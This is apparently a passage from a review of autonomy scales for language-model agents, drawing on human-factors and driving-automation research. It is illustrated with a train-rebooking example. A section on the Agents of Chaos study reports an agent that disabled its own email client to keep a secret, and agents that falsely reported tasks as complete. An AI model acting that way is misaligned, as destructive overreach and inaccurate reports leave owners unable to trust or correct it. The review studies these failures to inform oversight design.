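In a wider survey by the same researchers, 68% of deployed agents ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Teams said they had deliberately limited their systems to keep them reliable. The data come from April to November 2025, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each design is. Still, most of the systems in the interviews were workflows by Anthropic's definition.

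### The case against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) bases a policy argument on a scale of this kind. The four researchers, all at Hugging Face, adapted their company's grades into five levels and added a column showing who is in control. With a router, people control how each function works and the system controls when it runs. With a multi-step agent, people control only which functions exist. At the top level, the model writes and runs new code, and the column lists only the system.

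Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each step up the scale transfers control from people to the system.
2. Risks rise with that transfer. Mitchell and colleagues go through 14 values, among them accuracy, privacy and efficiency, and ask how each fares at higher levels. Efficiency could improve or suffer. For privacy, safety and security they find that the risks grow, partly because actions that are harmless one at a time can combine into something harmful.
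3. The top level removes a safeguard. At the four lower levels developers control the code that an agent can use, so they can block communication with outsiders, for instance. An agent that writes its own code can create breaches that they did not foresee, and might override human control altogether.
4. They find no clear benefit of full autonomy that would offset this, so developers should stop at semi-autonomous systems.

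They support the conclusion with an incident from 1980, when computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

The second step is plausible as a general tendency, but it is based on reasoning about examples, not measurements of harm at each level. The top level is a more serious problem because writing code is a poor sign that people have lost control. Mitchell and colleagues' sample program for this level writes code from a user's request and runs it. A chatbot that writes ten lines of code to add up train fares and runs them on an isolated machine with no network connection fits that description. A multi-step agent with a payment tool ranks lower, although only the agent can spend the traveller's money. The damage a system can do depends on what its code can reach and who can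 stop it, and the scale does not directly grade either factor.

Hugging Face's *smolagents* library supports agents that write their actions as code, and it offers several sandboxes, or isolated environments, for running that code. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* notes that containers like these make full autonomy less risky because they limit what an agent can affect.

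Mitchell and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because they count a system as fully autonomous only if it writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints". That condition would exempt the script that adds up fares, but it would also exempt most sandboxed coding agents, so the argument would apply to few systems in use. Lassiter and Bent say that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Without the condition, the argument counts against ordinary coding agents too, and the claim of no clear benefit becomes hard to defend, because these agents find their mistakes by running their own code. The objection does not affect a narrower conclusion, which is that developers should not combine free code execution with broad access and no reliable way to intervene.

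Other researchers see the danger elsewhere. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) define a fully autonomous system as one that can develop its own objectives, which an agent fixing a fault on request does not do. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) proposes limiting how many consecutive actions an agent may take unsupervised, however its developers built it. It argues that developers can recognise and exclude single harmful actions, but that nobody can be sure a sequence of thousands or millions of actions is harmless. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) grades code-writing systems by what they may do without permission. At its first level, the system writes code and the developer decides whether to copy each fragment into the project. Writing code is therefore near the bottom of this scale, whereas Mitchell and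 colleagues define the top of theirs as writing and running code.

The semi-autonomous alternative also has a weakness, which two of the same researchers later described. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision needs. People who approve many requests in a row stop reading them closely, and people who no longer do a task themselves become worse at judging whether it was done well. A confirmation button therefore does not guarantee human control. They propose better support for supervisors. Developers could, for example, group related actions for review or plant known errors to check that reviewers still notice them.

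### Scoring autonomy from source code

If autonomy depends on how developers wrote the program, an inspector should be able to assess it by reading the code. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, partly because inspection is cheaper and safer than running an unknown agent. Three researchers read the code of ten applications built on AutoGen, an open-source framework for systems in which one or more agents converse and use tools. They scored each application on five attributes. Two of these, actions and environment, concern the impact a system can have, and the other three concern oversight.

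| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Applications (lower / middle / higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code | 0 / 2 / 8 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Isolated container | Access to the internet and the host machine | 1 / 2 / 7 |
| Orchestration | Predetermined interactions | Flexible, with a limit | No limit | 2 / 5 / 3 |
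| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | 2 / 1 / 7 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 5 / 5 / 0 |

Many of the scores come from particular settings. AutoGen's `human_input_mode`, for example, can be "always", "terminate" or "never", matching the three levels of human involvement. Most applications kept the framework's default settings, so whoever chooses the defaults has considerable influence over how much oversight the finished products have. One exception, Composio, consistently ran code outside the protective container.

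The raters agreed fairly well, with an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.67 for orchestration but only 0.30 for actions, because developers can write their own tools or add other frameworks, and raters cannot tell from AutoGen's settings what these do.

The settings can mislead even where raters agree. An agent set to "always" may still carry on after a delay if the developer has also set an automatic reply. An application can consult the user through one agent while several others work without consulting anyone. For orchestration, Cihon and colleagues mainly look for a limit on the number of rounds, which determines when a loop must end but not who picks the steps inside it. The method is probably better at finding missing safeguards than at separating workflows from agents.

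### Chat products, learned control and harmless loops

The engineers' criterion fits a single run better than it fits an ordinary chat product, because the same product can meet it in one reply and not in the next. Suppose a traveller asks a chat product which earlier trains on Friday are cheaper. The model may search, find a timetable without prices, search again for fares and then answer, all within one reply. It has used tools in a loop to pursue a goal, so by Willison's definition the product is an agent for the length of that reply. If the next question needs no tool, the product behaves as a plain chatbot.

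Weber counts one model call for a chat, which leaves out the deep research functions in some chat products. For nested systems, Weber suggests classifying by what the user interacts with and noting the inner structure separately. A chat product with deep research would then still be called a chat, with a loop inside. This keeps the familiar names, but readers can no longer tell from the name who chose the steps.

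Another difficulty is that training can move control of the next step out of the code and into the model. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes how developers of early systems put planning in external programs, while newer models learn to plan and use tools during training. It dates the change in planning to o1, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts). The code for the open loop above would be the same for a weak model that gives up after one search and a strong one that compares every route.

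Conversely, a developer could prompt the model to read the booking, search the timetable and look up the fee, in that order. If the model reliably obeyed, the system would behave like the fixed chain, although someone inspecting the code would see an open loop. Cihon and colleagues accept that code inspection misses behaviour that appears only in use, and they present inspection as a complement to tests on running systems.

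The criterion is also a poor guide to the stakes. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed runs an agent that investigates faults in the company's software. It can read but not modify the live system, and it writes bug reports for engineers to review. This agent meets the criterion if the model directs the investigation, yet the worst it can do directly is mislead an engineer or waste time. The fixed chain for train tickets does not meet the criterion, but it spends money without asking for approval. Companies run many such workflows unattended, started by a schedule or an incoming message.

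Knowing who chooses the next step is therefore most useful for predicting behaviour. A developer can use it to judge whether they can test every route through the program or should test a sample of runs and monitor the system in use. It reveals little about what the system is permitted to do. A railway could limit its customers' losses by capping the amount that `rebook` may spend, and the cap would work the same way in the chain, the router and the loop.

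## Levels of automation: how work is divided between person and machine

Since the 1970s, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have graded how much of a job a machine does and how much it leaves to a person, mostly for pilots, plant operators and traffic controllers. They call these grades levels of automation. A spending cap limits the harm a system can do, but it does not determine the system's level of automation. The researchers have also run experiments on how people's performance and attention change when a machine takes over more of the job.

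### Ten levels

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people could operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody yet knew how to build a fully autonomous robot, so engineers wanted to put a computer between the operator and the arm. In one system at Sheridan and Verplank's MIT laboratory, an operator could record the steps for taking a nut off a bolt and dropping it in a box, then press a button to have the arm repeat them. The operator could take back control immediately by pulling on the control stick.

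The ten levels describe how such a computer and its operator might share a job. The right-hand column applies them to the train booking.

| Level | What the machine does | Train example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the person has worked out and decided | Processes the change after the traveller fills in every field |
| 2 | Helps by working out the options | Lists Friday's earlier trains |
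| 3 | Also suggests one option, which the person need not follow | Lists the trains and recommends the 15:10 |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not take | Names only the 15:10 and leaves the booking to the traveller |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Fills in the form and waits for a click |
| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it | Announces that it will rebook at noon unless the traveller objects |
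| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports what it did | Rebooks and sends the new time and price |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked | Rebooks and keeps a record the traveller can request |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports if it decides the person should know | Rebooks and mentions it only if the departure station has changed |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | Watches fares and changes the ticket whenever it judges a change worthwhile |

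Up to level 4, the machine only suggests. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action. If the traveller's phone is off all morning, a level 5 system leaves the old ticket alone and a level 6 system replaces it, though both may have picked the same new train. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the traveller finds out afterwards. This matters because a traveller who isn't told about the change may turn up for the 17:40 with a ticket for the 15:10.

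Later versions of the scale changed some of the wording. PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, prints a revised version in which the machine still performs the operation at level 1. In the 2000 restatement by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the computer offers no help at that level, and at level 6 the person has only a restricted time to object, where the original allowed plenty of time. A ten-second countdown before a payment would satisfy the restatement but hardly the original, so "level 6" can describe quite different degrees of protection.

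The scale mostly grades how the machine chooses and carries out an action, and covers little of the work that comes before the choice. An assistant that reads one timetable and an assistant that compares two hundred pages of fare rules would both be at level 2 if each ends by listing options.

### Four functions, graded separately

In the same paper, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divide a task into four functions and grade each one from low to high. In a hospital, automation could take over any of them:

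- *Acquiring information.* A monitor draws attention to a patient's abnormal symptoms.
- *Analysing information.* A program combines the symptoms into a diagnosis.
- *Selecting a decision.* A program recommends or chooses a treatment.
- *Carrying it out.* An infusion pump delivers the drug.

The grades are largely independent of each other. A hospital can fully automate diagnosis and leave treatment to a doctor, or it can have software choose the treatment automatically based on a doctor's diagnosis.

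The table lists grades of this kind for four systems built on language models. The grades are judgements about typical designs, and changing a system's settings could change its grade.

| System | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting a decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval assistant | High: finds the timetable and fare rules | Medium: summarises the relevant passages | Low: lists trains that fit | None |
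| Research assistant that writes a report | High: chooses and reads many sources | High: compares them and draws conclusions | Low: may recommend, but the reader decides | None |
| Coding assistant that asks before each command | High: reads files and error messages | High: works out the likely fault | Medium: picks each command but needs approval | High: runs each approved command itself |
| Agent that rebooks the train | High: searches trains and fares | High: weighs the saving against the fee | High: picks the train without asking | High: changes the booking and pays |

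All four systems acquire information with little help, so they don't differ in that column. Only the retrieval assistant stands apart in the analysis column, and the larger differences are in the last two columns. The research assistant looks less autonomous here than it did when systems were graded by who chooses the next step. It may decide on fifty searches in a row, but the grid counts these as acquiring information because the task is the reader's decision. If the task were the search itself, each choice of a query would be a decision and each search an action. Anyone using the grid therefore has to specify the task first.

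A single grade for a whole system, like the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, can hide large differences. Suppose someone grades four functions from 0 to 3 (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an option and acting on it) and takes the average. A research assistant that compares every train and fare but recommends nothing scores 3, 3, 0 and 0, an average of 1.5. A 1.5 could also describe a booking service that scores 0, 0, 3 and 3. The traveller looks up the trains, works out which ones they could catch and types in the list, then the service picks one by a fixed rule and buys the ticket without asking. A mistake by the research assistant misleads the traveller, who may still notice it before paying, but a mistake by the booking service costs money straight away, however careful the traveller's own research was.

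The average isn't really meaningful either, because the grades only rank systems, and nobody has established that a step up in analysis equals a step up in action. For this reason, Linda Onnasch and colleagues, who compared automated systems across many experiments, ranked one system above another only if it automated a later function, reached a higher level within a function, or both. If one system automated a later function but the other reached a higher level, they treated the pair as impossible to rank.

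### Endsley and Kaber's division of roles

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided the work slightly differently and tested the resulting scheme. Its four roles are monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. The person, the computer or both can perform each role.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
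|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
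| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Higher levels generally give more of the work to the computer, but some steps also return work to the person. Between levels 6 and 7, the computer takes over generating options completely, while selecting returns to the person alone. A rigid system resembles a booking assistant that offers three trains, from which the traveller must choose without being able to add others.

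Endsley and Kaber had thirty people perform a simulated control task under various levels of automation, and made the automation fail several times to see how well participants recovered. Participants performed best in normal operation when the computer implemented the actions, but they recovered less well from failures when they had played no part in implementing them. When people and the computer generated options together, they did worse than either did alone. When the computer selected the option, performance improved only slightly, but participants reported less workload and had better situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next.

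These results don't suggest a simple rule. Contrary to what one might expect, people's awareness of events improved when they no longer made the decisions, possibly because they had more attention to spare for the display. The result on joint options might also worry designers of assistants that brainstorm with their users, but generating options under time pressure in a simulator is very different from planning a trip.

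### What happens when automation fails

Bainbridge (1983) had already explained why partial automation can make an operator's job harder. Designers automate the routine work and leave the person responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator then gets less practice at controlling the process by hand but has to take over when it goes wrong. Later researchers called this the out-of-the-loop problem, and the intermediate levels in Endsley and Kaber's scheme were partly meant to solve it.

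Individual experiments had produced mixed results on how much automation was too much. In 2014, Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two co-authors combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. They tested whether more automation improves results while it works but makes them worse when it fails. Wickens called this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder.

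The experiments measured too many different things for a simple average, so the researchers ranked the versions within each experiment from least to most automated, then ranked them again by their results. They treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the orders agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated. A high value means results changed consistently as automation increased, whether or not the changes were large.

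| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while it worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The gain in routine performance is the best-supported result. The workload figure did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Workload fell with more automation in six of the experiments behind that figure, rose in two and did not change in four. Endsley and Kaber's experiment was one of the two, and it counted as a strong rise (+0.80) even though they found less workload when the computer selected the option. Both results can be true because their ten levels change several roles at once, but the single figure doesn't show the reduction,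 which a designer would most want to know about.

Results for situation awareness were also mixed. It fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The researchers still found no middle level of automation that brought benefits without drawbacks, and they rejected the advice that medium automation is best.

They then looked for the point at which the drawbacks become serious. In six experiments that compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also supported the choice of action, tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and dropped to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that the drawbacks become serious when automation goes from analysing information to helping select actions. They argue that choosing an action makes people keep track of the situation, much as people remember words better when they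 produce the words themselves.

The explanation is plausible, but the −0.90 rests on less evidence than it appears to. The study-by-study results suggest that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Their values were −0.82 and −1, which average to about −0.9, and Onnasch and a co-author of the meta-analysis helped run both experiments. The evidence supports the boundary better as an idea about why people lose track than as a measured threshold.

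### The dispute over expert operators

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning examined the other four in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* and found little sign of the lumberjack effect. More automation was associated with worse routine performance in one experiment on military personnel, who were working outside their specialism. It made no difference in another military experiment or in one with air traffic controllers, and it improved routine performance in one with airline pilots. Only the experiment with controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no relation between that performance and the degree of automation.

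Jamieson and Skraaning came to their doubts through a long series of studies in realistic control-room simulators. Their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), list seven of these between 1997 and 2004, on subjects such as trust, teamwork and automated procedures. They later gave a full report of the study they had set against the meta-analysis in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). In that study, crews of licensed nuclear operators worked through test procedures in a simulator that reproduced the whole control room. They used a computerised procedure system at four levels, from manual work to the highest degree of support. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling a fault, and their situation awareness improved.

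Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, because the procedure system kept working when a valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed. Help that stays available during a fault would naturally help people deal with it. A proper test would have required the procedure system itself to break down or give wrong instructions.

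That objection is hard to answer, and the one about awareness is also strong. The experimenters measured whether operators knew which plant readings mattered most at a given moment. An operator can know that the state of a valve is important and still not know whether the valve is open. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, since they reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. Wickens and colleagues add that eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a real difference in how crews handled the fault.

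They also quote Jamieson and Skraaning as saying that the study did not measure routine performance. But the table in Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier critique lists "no relation" under routine performance for what appears to be the same experiment, so that entry deserves some caution.

The reply does not show that the meta-analysis holds for expert work, and Wickens and colleagues do not claim that it does. They accept that the original data lacked experienced operators in realistic settings and call the question open. *Impact of Automation*, by Balfe and colleagues, offers some further evidence from railway signalling. As automation increased, workload fell during disruption as well as in normal running, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level. A middle level gave much of the benefit, possibly at lower cost. But a disrupted timetable, like a stuck valve, is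 a problem in the system people control, not a failure of the automation. By 2024 the two sides were arguing about what "automation failure" should mean.

### What carries over to language models

If the critical boundary holds for language models, an assistant can cross it without becoming an agent. The meta-analysis counted a recommendation as support for selecting an action, even if the person still had to carry it out. A retrieval assistant that lists Friday's trains and fares stays below the boundary, but it crosses once it recommends the 15:10, even if it cannot make the booking. People might therefore start to lose track of a task while using only an assistant.

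The boundary also casts doubt on approval buttons. A coding assistant that asks before each command lets its user veto the command, but the assistant has already chosen it. If choosing keeps people aware, approving forty commands in a row may do little to help them understand the program. This fits Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's worry that people who supervise agents gradually lose the ability to do it well. A user who picks the approach and then lets the assistant run the commands might understand the program better, even with fewer approvals, though none of these experiments tested that.

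The decline in performance after a breakdown came from experiments in which the automation stopped and people had to take over by hand. A language-model agent can fail like that, for instance if the railway's website locks it out after it has cancelled the old ticket. But it can also carry on and make a convincing mistake, such as booking a ticket for the wrong Friday, and much of the concern about language models is about errors that nobody spots. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice without noticing as a sign of poor situation awareness, where the evidence was weaker and more divided than the evidence on breakdowns.

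Time pressure also differs. A reactor keeps changing while its operators work out what has happened, but a wrong train ticket stays the same, and a traveller can check the date in a few seconds. Software is closer to the control room in one respect, because somebody has to maintain the code after the assistant has finished. Researchers can test operators' situation awareness by pausing a simulation and asking about its current state. An experimenter could adapt this test by asking a user, halfway through a coding session, which files the assistant had changed and why.

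Some researchers have begun to experiment with how work is divided between people and language-model agents. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card, in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much users took part in each stage. The agents worked well when the plan was good and users were involved where needed during execution. But participants also trusted wrong plans that looked plausible.

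That design separates the automation of planning from the automation of execution, broadly in line with the four-function model. It also includes the convincing mistakes that older experiments on breakdowns mostly left out. It is less informative about complacency, which in human-factors research tends to develop after a long period of reliable service. To study complacency, researchers would need to let people use an agent successfully for weeks before it made a mistake, such as booking the wrong train.

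## Autonomy levels for robots and vehicles, and their use for language models

Before selling a car that can drive itself some of the time, its maker has to decide who takes over when the automation stops, how much warning the driver gets, and what the car does if the driver doesn't respond. The best-known scale of driving automation deals with these questions, and several research groups have adapted it for agents built on language models.

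### Six levels of driving

SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, defines the driving levels in J3016. The levels differ in who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and responds to events, who takes over when the system cannot continue, and what conditions the system may operate in.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Taking over | Conditions |
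|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1. Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2. Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3. Conditional | System | System | A person who stays ready | Limited |
| 4. High | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5. Full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

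The person's job changes most between levels 2 and 4. At level 2 the driver has to supervise all the time. At level 3 the person can stop watching the road but must be able to respond when the car issues a request to intervene. The car can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. SAE International compares this to noticing a fire alarm, which people can do without monitoring it. At level 4 nobody has to respond. If the system can't continue, it brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", which is a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on.

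The permitted conditions are called the operational design domain. For example, a level 3 feature might work only in slow motorway traffic. Level 5 has no such limits, although a snowstorm too severe for a typically skilled human driver may also stop the car.

SAE International treats its levels as categories, not a ranking, and rules out fractions such as 2.5, because a higher level does not mean better technology. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have operated at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 car for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

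A level applies to the driving feature in use, so one car can have level 1 cruise control and level 4 valet parking. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, because no set of tests could establish the level conclusively. Someone who falls asleep while using a level 3 feature still has the role of taking over, even though they can't perform it. The levels don't cover decisions about whether, when and where to travel. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced driving systems obey their users' commands.

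### Grading robots by task and surroundings

The driving levels grade only one task, driving. NIST, the US standards institute, wanted a framework that would also cover search-and-rescue robots, underwater vehicles and factory machines. Government laboratories, military users and contractors developed it in workshops that began in 2003. The 2007 version of the framework, called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), grades a system on three axes: the complexity of its missions, the complexity of its environment and its independence from humans.

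Each axis score is a weighted average of more detailed measurements, such as the percentage of a mission that the machine's own processors plan and carry out. The group didn't average the three axis scores because it thought a single number would probably oversimplify. It also renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability".

The group used a washing machine to explain why independence alone is not enough for high autonomy. The machine needs no help during a wash cycle, but nobody would call it highly autonomous, because its job is simple. ALFUS defines autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, plan, decide and act in pursuit of its assigned goals. Feng and colleagues define it differently, and their calculator agent counts as highly autonomous even though it is as simple as the washing machine.

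ALFUS covers only physical machines, but its axes would also distinguish some software agents that other scales grade the same. Suppose one agent changes a ticket on a single railway's website and another rearranges a journey through four countries, using booking sites it has never encountered. If both finish without help and report the result, they get the same grade on Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, but ALFUS would score the second agent higher on mission and environmental complexity.

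Beer, Fisk and Rogers proposed a ten-level scale for robots in 2014. Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) describes it as mainly a way to divide sensing, planning and acting between a person and a robot. Mirsky lists the levels under the names that Endsley and Kaber used, but the 2014 paper has its own names, such as "teleoperation" (control from a distance).

Sensing is harder to separate from acting in a software agent than in a robot with a camera, because a software agent often has to act to get information. On some booking sites, for instance, selecting a seat to see its final price might also reserve it for a few minutes.

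### How researchers adapted the driving levels

Mirsky's scale has six levels, like J3016, but it covers artificial agents of any kind. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have also adapted the driving levels. The last column below applies Mirsky's levels to the train booking.

| Level | Mirsky's example | Train example |
|---|---|---|
| L0. No autonomy | A factory arm that repeats fixed motions even if a part is missing | A script that always selects the 15:10 |
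| L1. Support | A grammar checker that suggests corrections | Suggests a train for the traveller to book |
| L2. Occasional autonomy | A robot vacuum that needs help with new obstacles | Searches and fills in forms, but gets stuck on an unfamiliar page |
| L3. Limited autonomy | A surgical robot that stitches a wound and calls a surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding | Rebooks, but hands the job back if it recognises that it can't interpret the fare rules |
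| L4. Full autonomy under constraints | A warehouse robot in a fenced area, which supervisors can override | Makes every change on one railway unless the traveller overrides it |
| L5. Full autonomy | A system that runs a farm without oversight | Manages all the traveller's journeys |

At L3 the agent must be able to decide when to return control to a person, so it has to judge its own competence as well as the task. An L2 agent may stop at the same point, but only because it has run out of things to try.

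Mirsky is also interested in agents that refuse or override instructions, as a guide dog does when its handler tells it to step in front of a car. At L3, control can pass from the person to the machine. In one example, a surgical robot pauses a human operator's stitching when it detects bleeding. J3016 leaves out comparable interventions, such as automatic emergency braking, because they last only a moment and do not change the driver's role.

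Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Agents*, followed J3016 more closely. Data agents are systems that use language models to manage databases, clean data or analyse it. Vendors and researchers apply the term to anything from a chatbot that suggests a database query to a supposed "data scientist", much as people once used "self-driving" for very different cars. The survey proposes these levels:

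- *L0.* People do all the work.
- *L1.* The agent answers questions and suggests code, which people check and run.
- *L2.* The agent uses tools and reacts to the results, within a sequence of steps that people designed.
- *L3.* The agent designs the sequence itself, under human supervision.
- *L4.* The agent looks for problems worth solving and deals with them unsupervised.
- *L5.* The agent invents new methods.

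In *Data Agents*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same levels and call some research systems "Proto-L3". These systems can plan work across several stages, but usually in restricted environments with tools and data that people have selected.

The names of the upper levels come from J3016, but their meanings have changed. A person supervises a data agent at L3, whereas a level 3 car is meant to drive without supervision. Under J3016's division of roles, a data agent whose user has to keep checking its work resembles a level 2 car. An L4 data agent chooses its own problems, which is comparable to a car choosing its destination, a task J3016 excludes at every level. L5 concerns the agent's inventiveness rather than the conditions in which it can work. The data-agent scale is still useful for describing who designs a workflow, but someone who knows the driving levels could easily misread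 it.

Scales for medical agents have a similar problem. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) draw on driving and surgical robotics for a three-level scale in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*. Their highest level, "fully autonomous operation", still lets the agent pass exceptional cases to a human. If the agent relies on the human to take over, its role is closer to level 3 in J3016 than to level 5. They conclude that no current system fully reaches their highest level.

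### Why the *Agents of Chaos* agents were placed at L2

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), including Mirsky, applied Mirsky's scale to agents in use. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, stored memory and messaging services. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine and could send email, chat with people and run commands. Over two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents and often tried to make them fail.

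The researchers judged that the agents appeared to operate at L2. The agents could manage files, send email and run commands by themselves, but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner. Getting stuck and waiting did not count as a handover.

An agent that wrongly registers a job as finished has no reason to hand it over. In one case, an agent trying to keep a secret confidential had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email client altogether, without properly verifying that the secret was gone. In several other cases, agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the machine showed that they had not.

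However, these agents usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously, and they passed some suspicious emails on to a person. The number of requests therefore cannot show whether an agent has reached L3, which depends on whether it asks for help at the right times.

Suppose 10 out of 100 ticket changes are too difficult for an agent. If it asks for help every time, it catches all 10 but interrupts the traveller unnecessarily 90 times. Another agent asks 12 times and catches 9 of the 10, so it makes 3 unnecessary requests and misses 1 difficult case. The second agent is much closer to L3, but whether it is reliable enough depends on what a wrong ticket costs.

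*Agents of Chaos* can't provide such figures because its researchers were looking for individual failures, which show that something can go wrong but not how often. Scheduled tasks failed frequently during the study, which may partly explain why the agents did so little without prompting. The L2 grade seems reasonable for those agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, but it does not establish a limit for language-model agents in general.

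The researchers also graded behaviour, whereas SAE International grades design. Under J3016's approach, a manufacturer that built an agent to hand over difficult cases would call it level 3 and treat a missed handover as a fault. With OpenClaw, one organisation supplies the model, others write the software and the owner chooses the settings, so it isn't obvious who would count as the manufacturer. Grading behaviour avoids that problem, but the grade may change whenever someone updates the model.

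### Applying the driving terms to a train booking

Suppose a developer wants to describe the rebooking agent in the same terms as a car feature.

**Permitted conditions.** The agent might be allowed to handle changes for one passenger, on one railway's website, up to a fixed price. The scaffold can enforce all of these limits by blocking other websites and rejecting payments above the maximum. A rule that the agent should handle only ordinary tickets is harder to enforce, because the agent has to recognise an unusual clause in the fare rules and may misread it. Cars have similar difficulties with faded lane markings, but many of their limits, such as speed and location, are easy to measure.

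A general-purpose agent has no comparable set of conditions. After changing the ticket, the traveller might ask it to claim a refund, then to write to a landlord. The developer can't specify suitable conditions for tasks nobody has thought of yet. Level 5 doesn't fit the agent either, because it relies on a comparison with a typically skilled driver, and no person is typically skilled at every task a user might request. Luo and colleagues list the definition of "safe operating regions" as an unsolved problem for data agents.

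Many of an agent's questions are not takeover requests in J3016's sense. SAE International gives the example of a level 4 vehicle that stops in front of a large object. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The remote assistant has given advice, but the vehicle still does the driving. When Claude asks whether to fetch an expense policy and then continues with the claim, the user's role is much like the remote assistant's.

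In a real takeover, the agent would tell the traveller that it cannot work out whether the ticket allows a change, that the 17:40 booking is still valid, and that the traveller should contact the railway. The traveller would usually have much longer to respond than a driver has. But level 3 depends on someone being available, and the traveller may be in a meeting with their phone off. To handle that, the agent has to reach a safe stop without help, as a level 4 car does.

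The agent can stop safely at any point before it changes anything, because the old ticket remains valid. If it stops after cancelling that ticket but before buying another, the traveller has no seat. The developer could have the agent buy the new ticket first, but an interruption might then leave the traveller paying for both. Ideally, the railway would offer a single operation that either completes the exchange or leaves the original booking unchanged.

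A level 4 car may delay a passenger's request to switch off the system, while a level 3 car has to comply immediately. A short delay could also help the traveller if it let the agent buy the replacement ticket before stopping. But a stop button that doesn't stop the agent at once is risky, so the developer would need to limit the delay to specific steps and tell users about it.

An agent also has to stop somewhere acceptable. J3016 lets the minimal risk condition vary with the failure, and the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a critique of this part of the definition. If a car meets level 4 by making whatever stop it can, then a car that always stops in its lane qualifies, and level 3 effectively disappears. The critique proposes separating the stop a car can attain from the stop people should expect, given the road and the rest of the vehicle. If a collision with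 a deer disables the system's sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the car can do, but it has still failed if a working system could have reached the shoulder. Stopping in the lane is acceptable if a blizzard has blocked the road for everyone.

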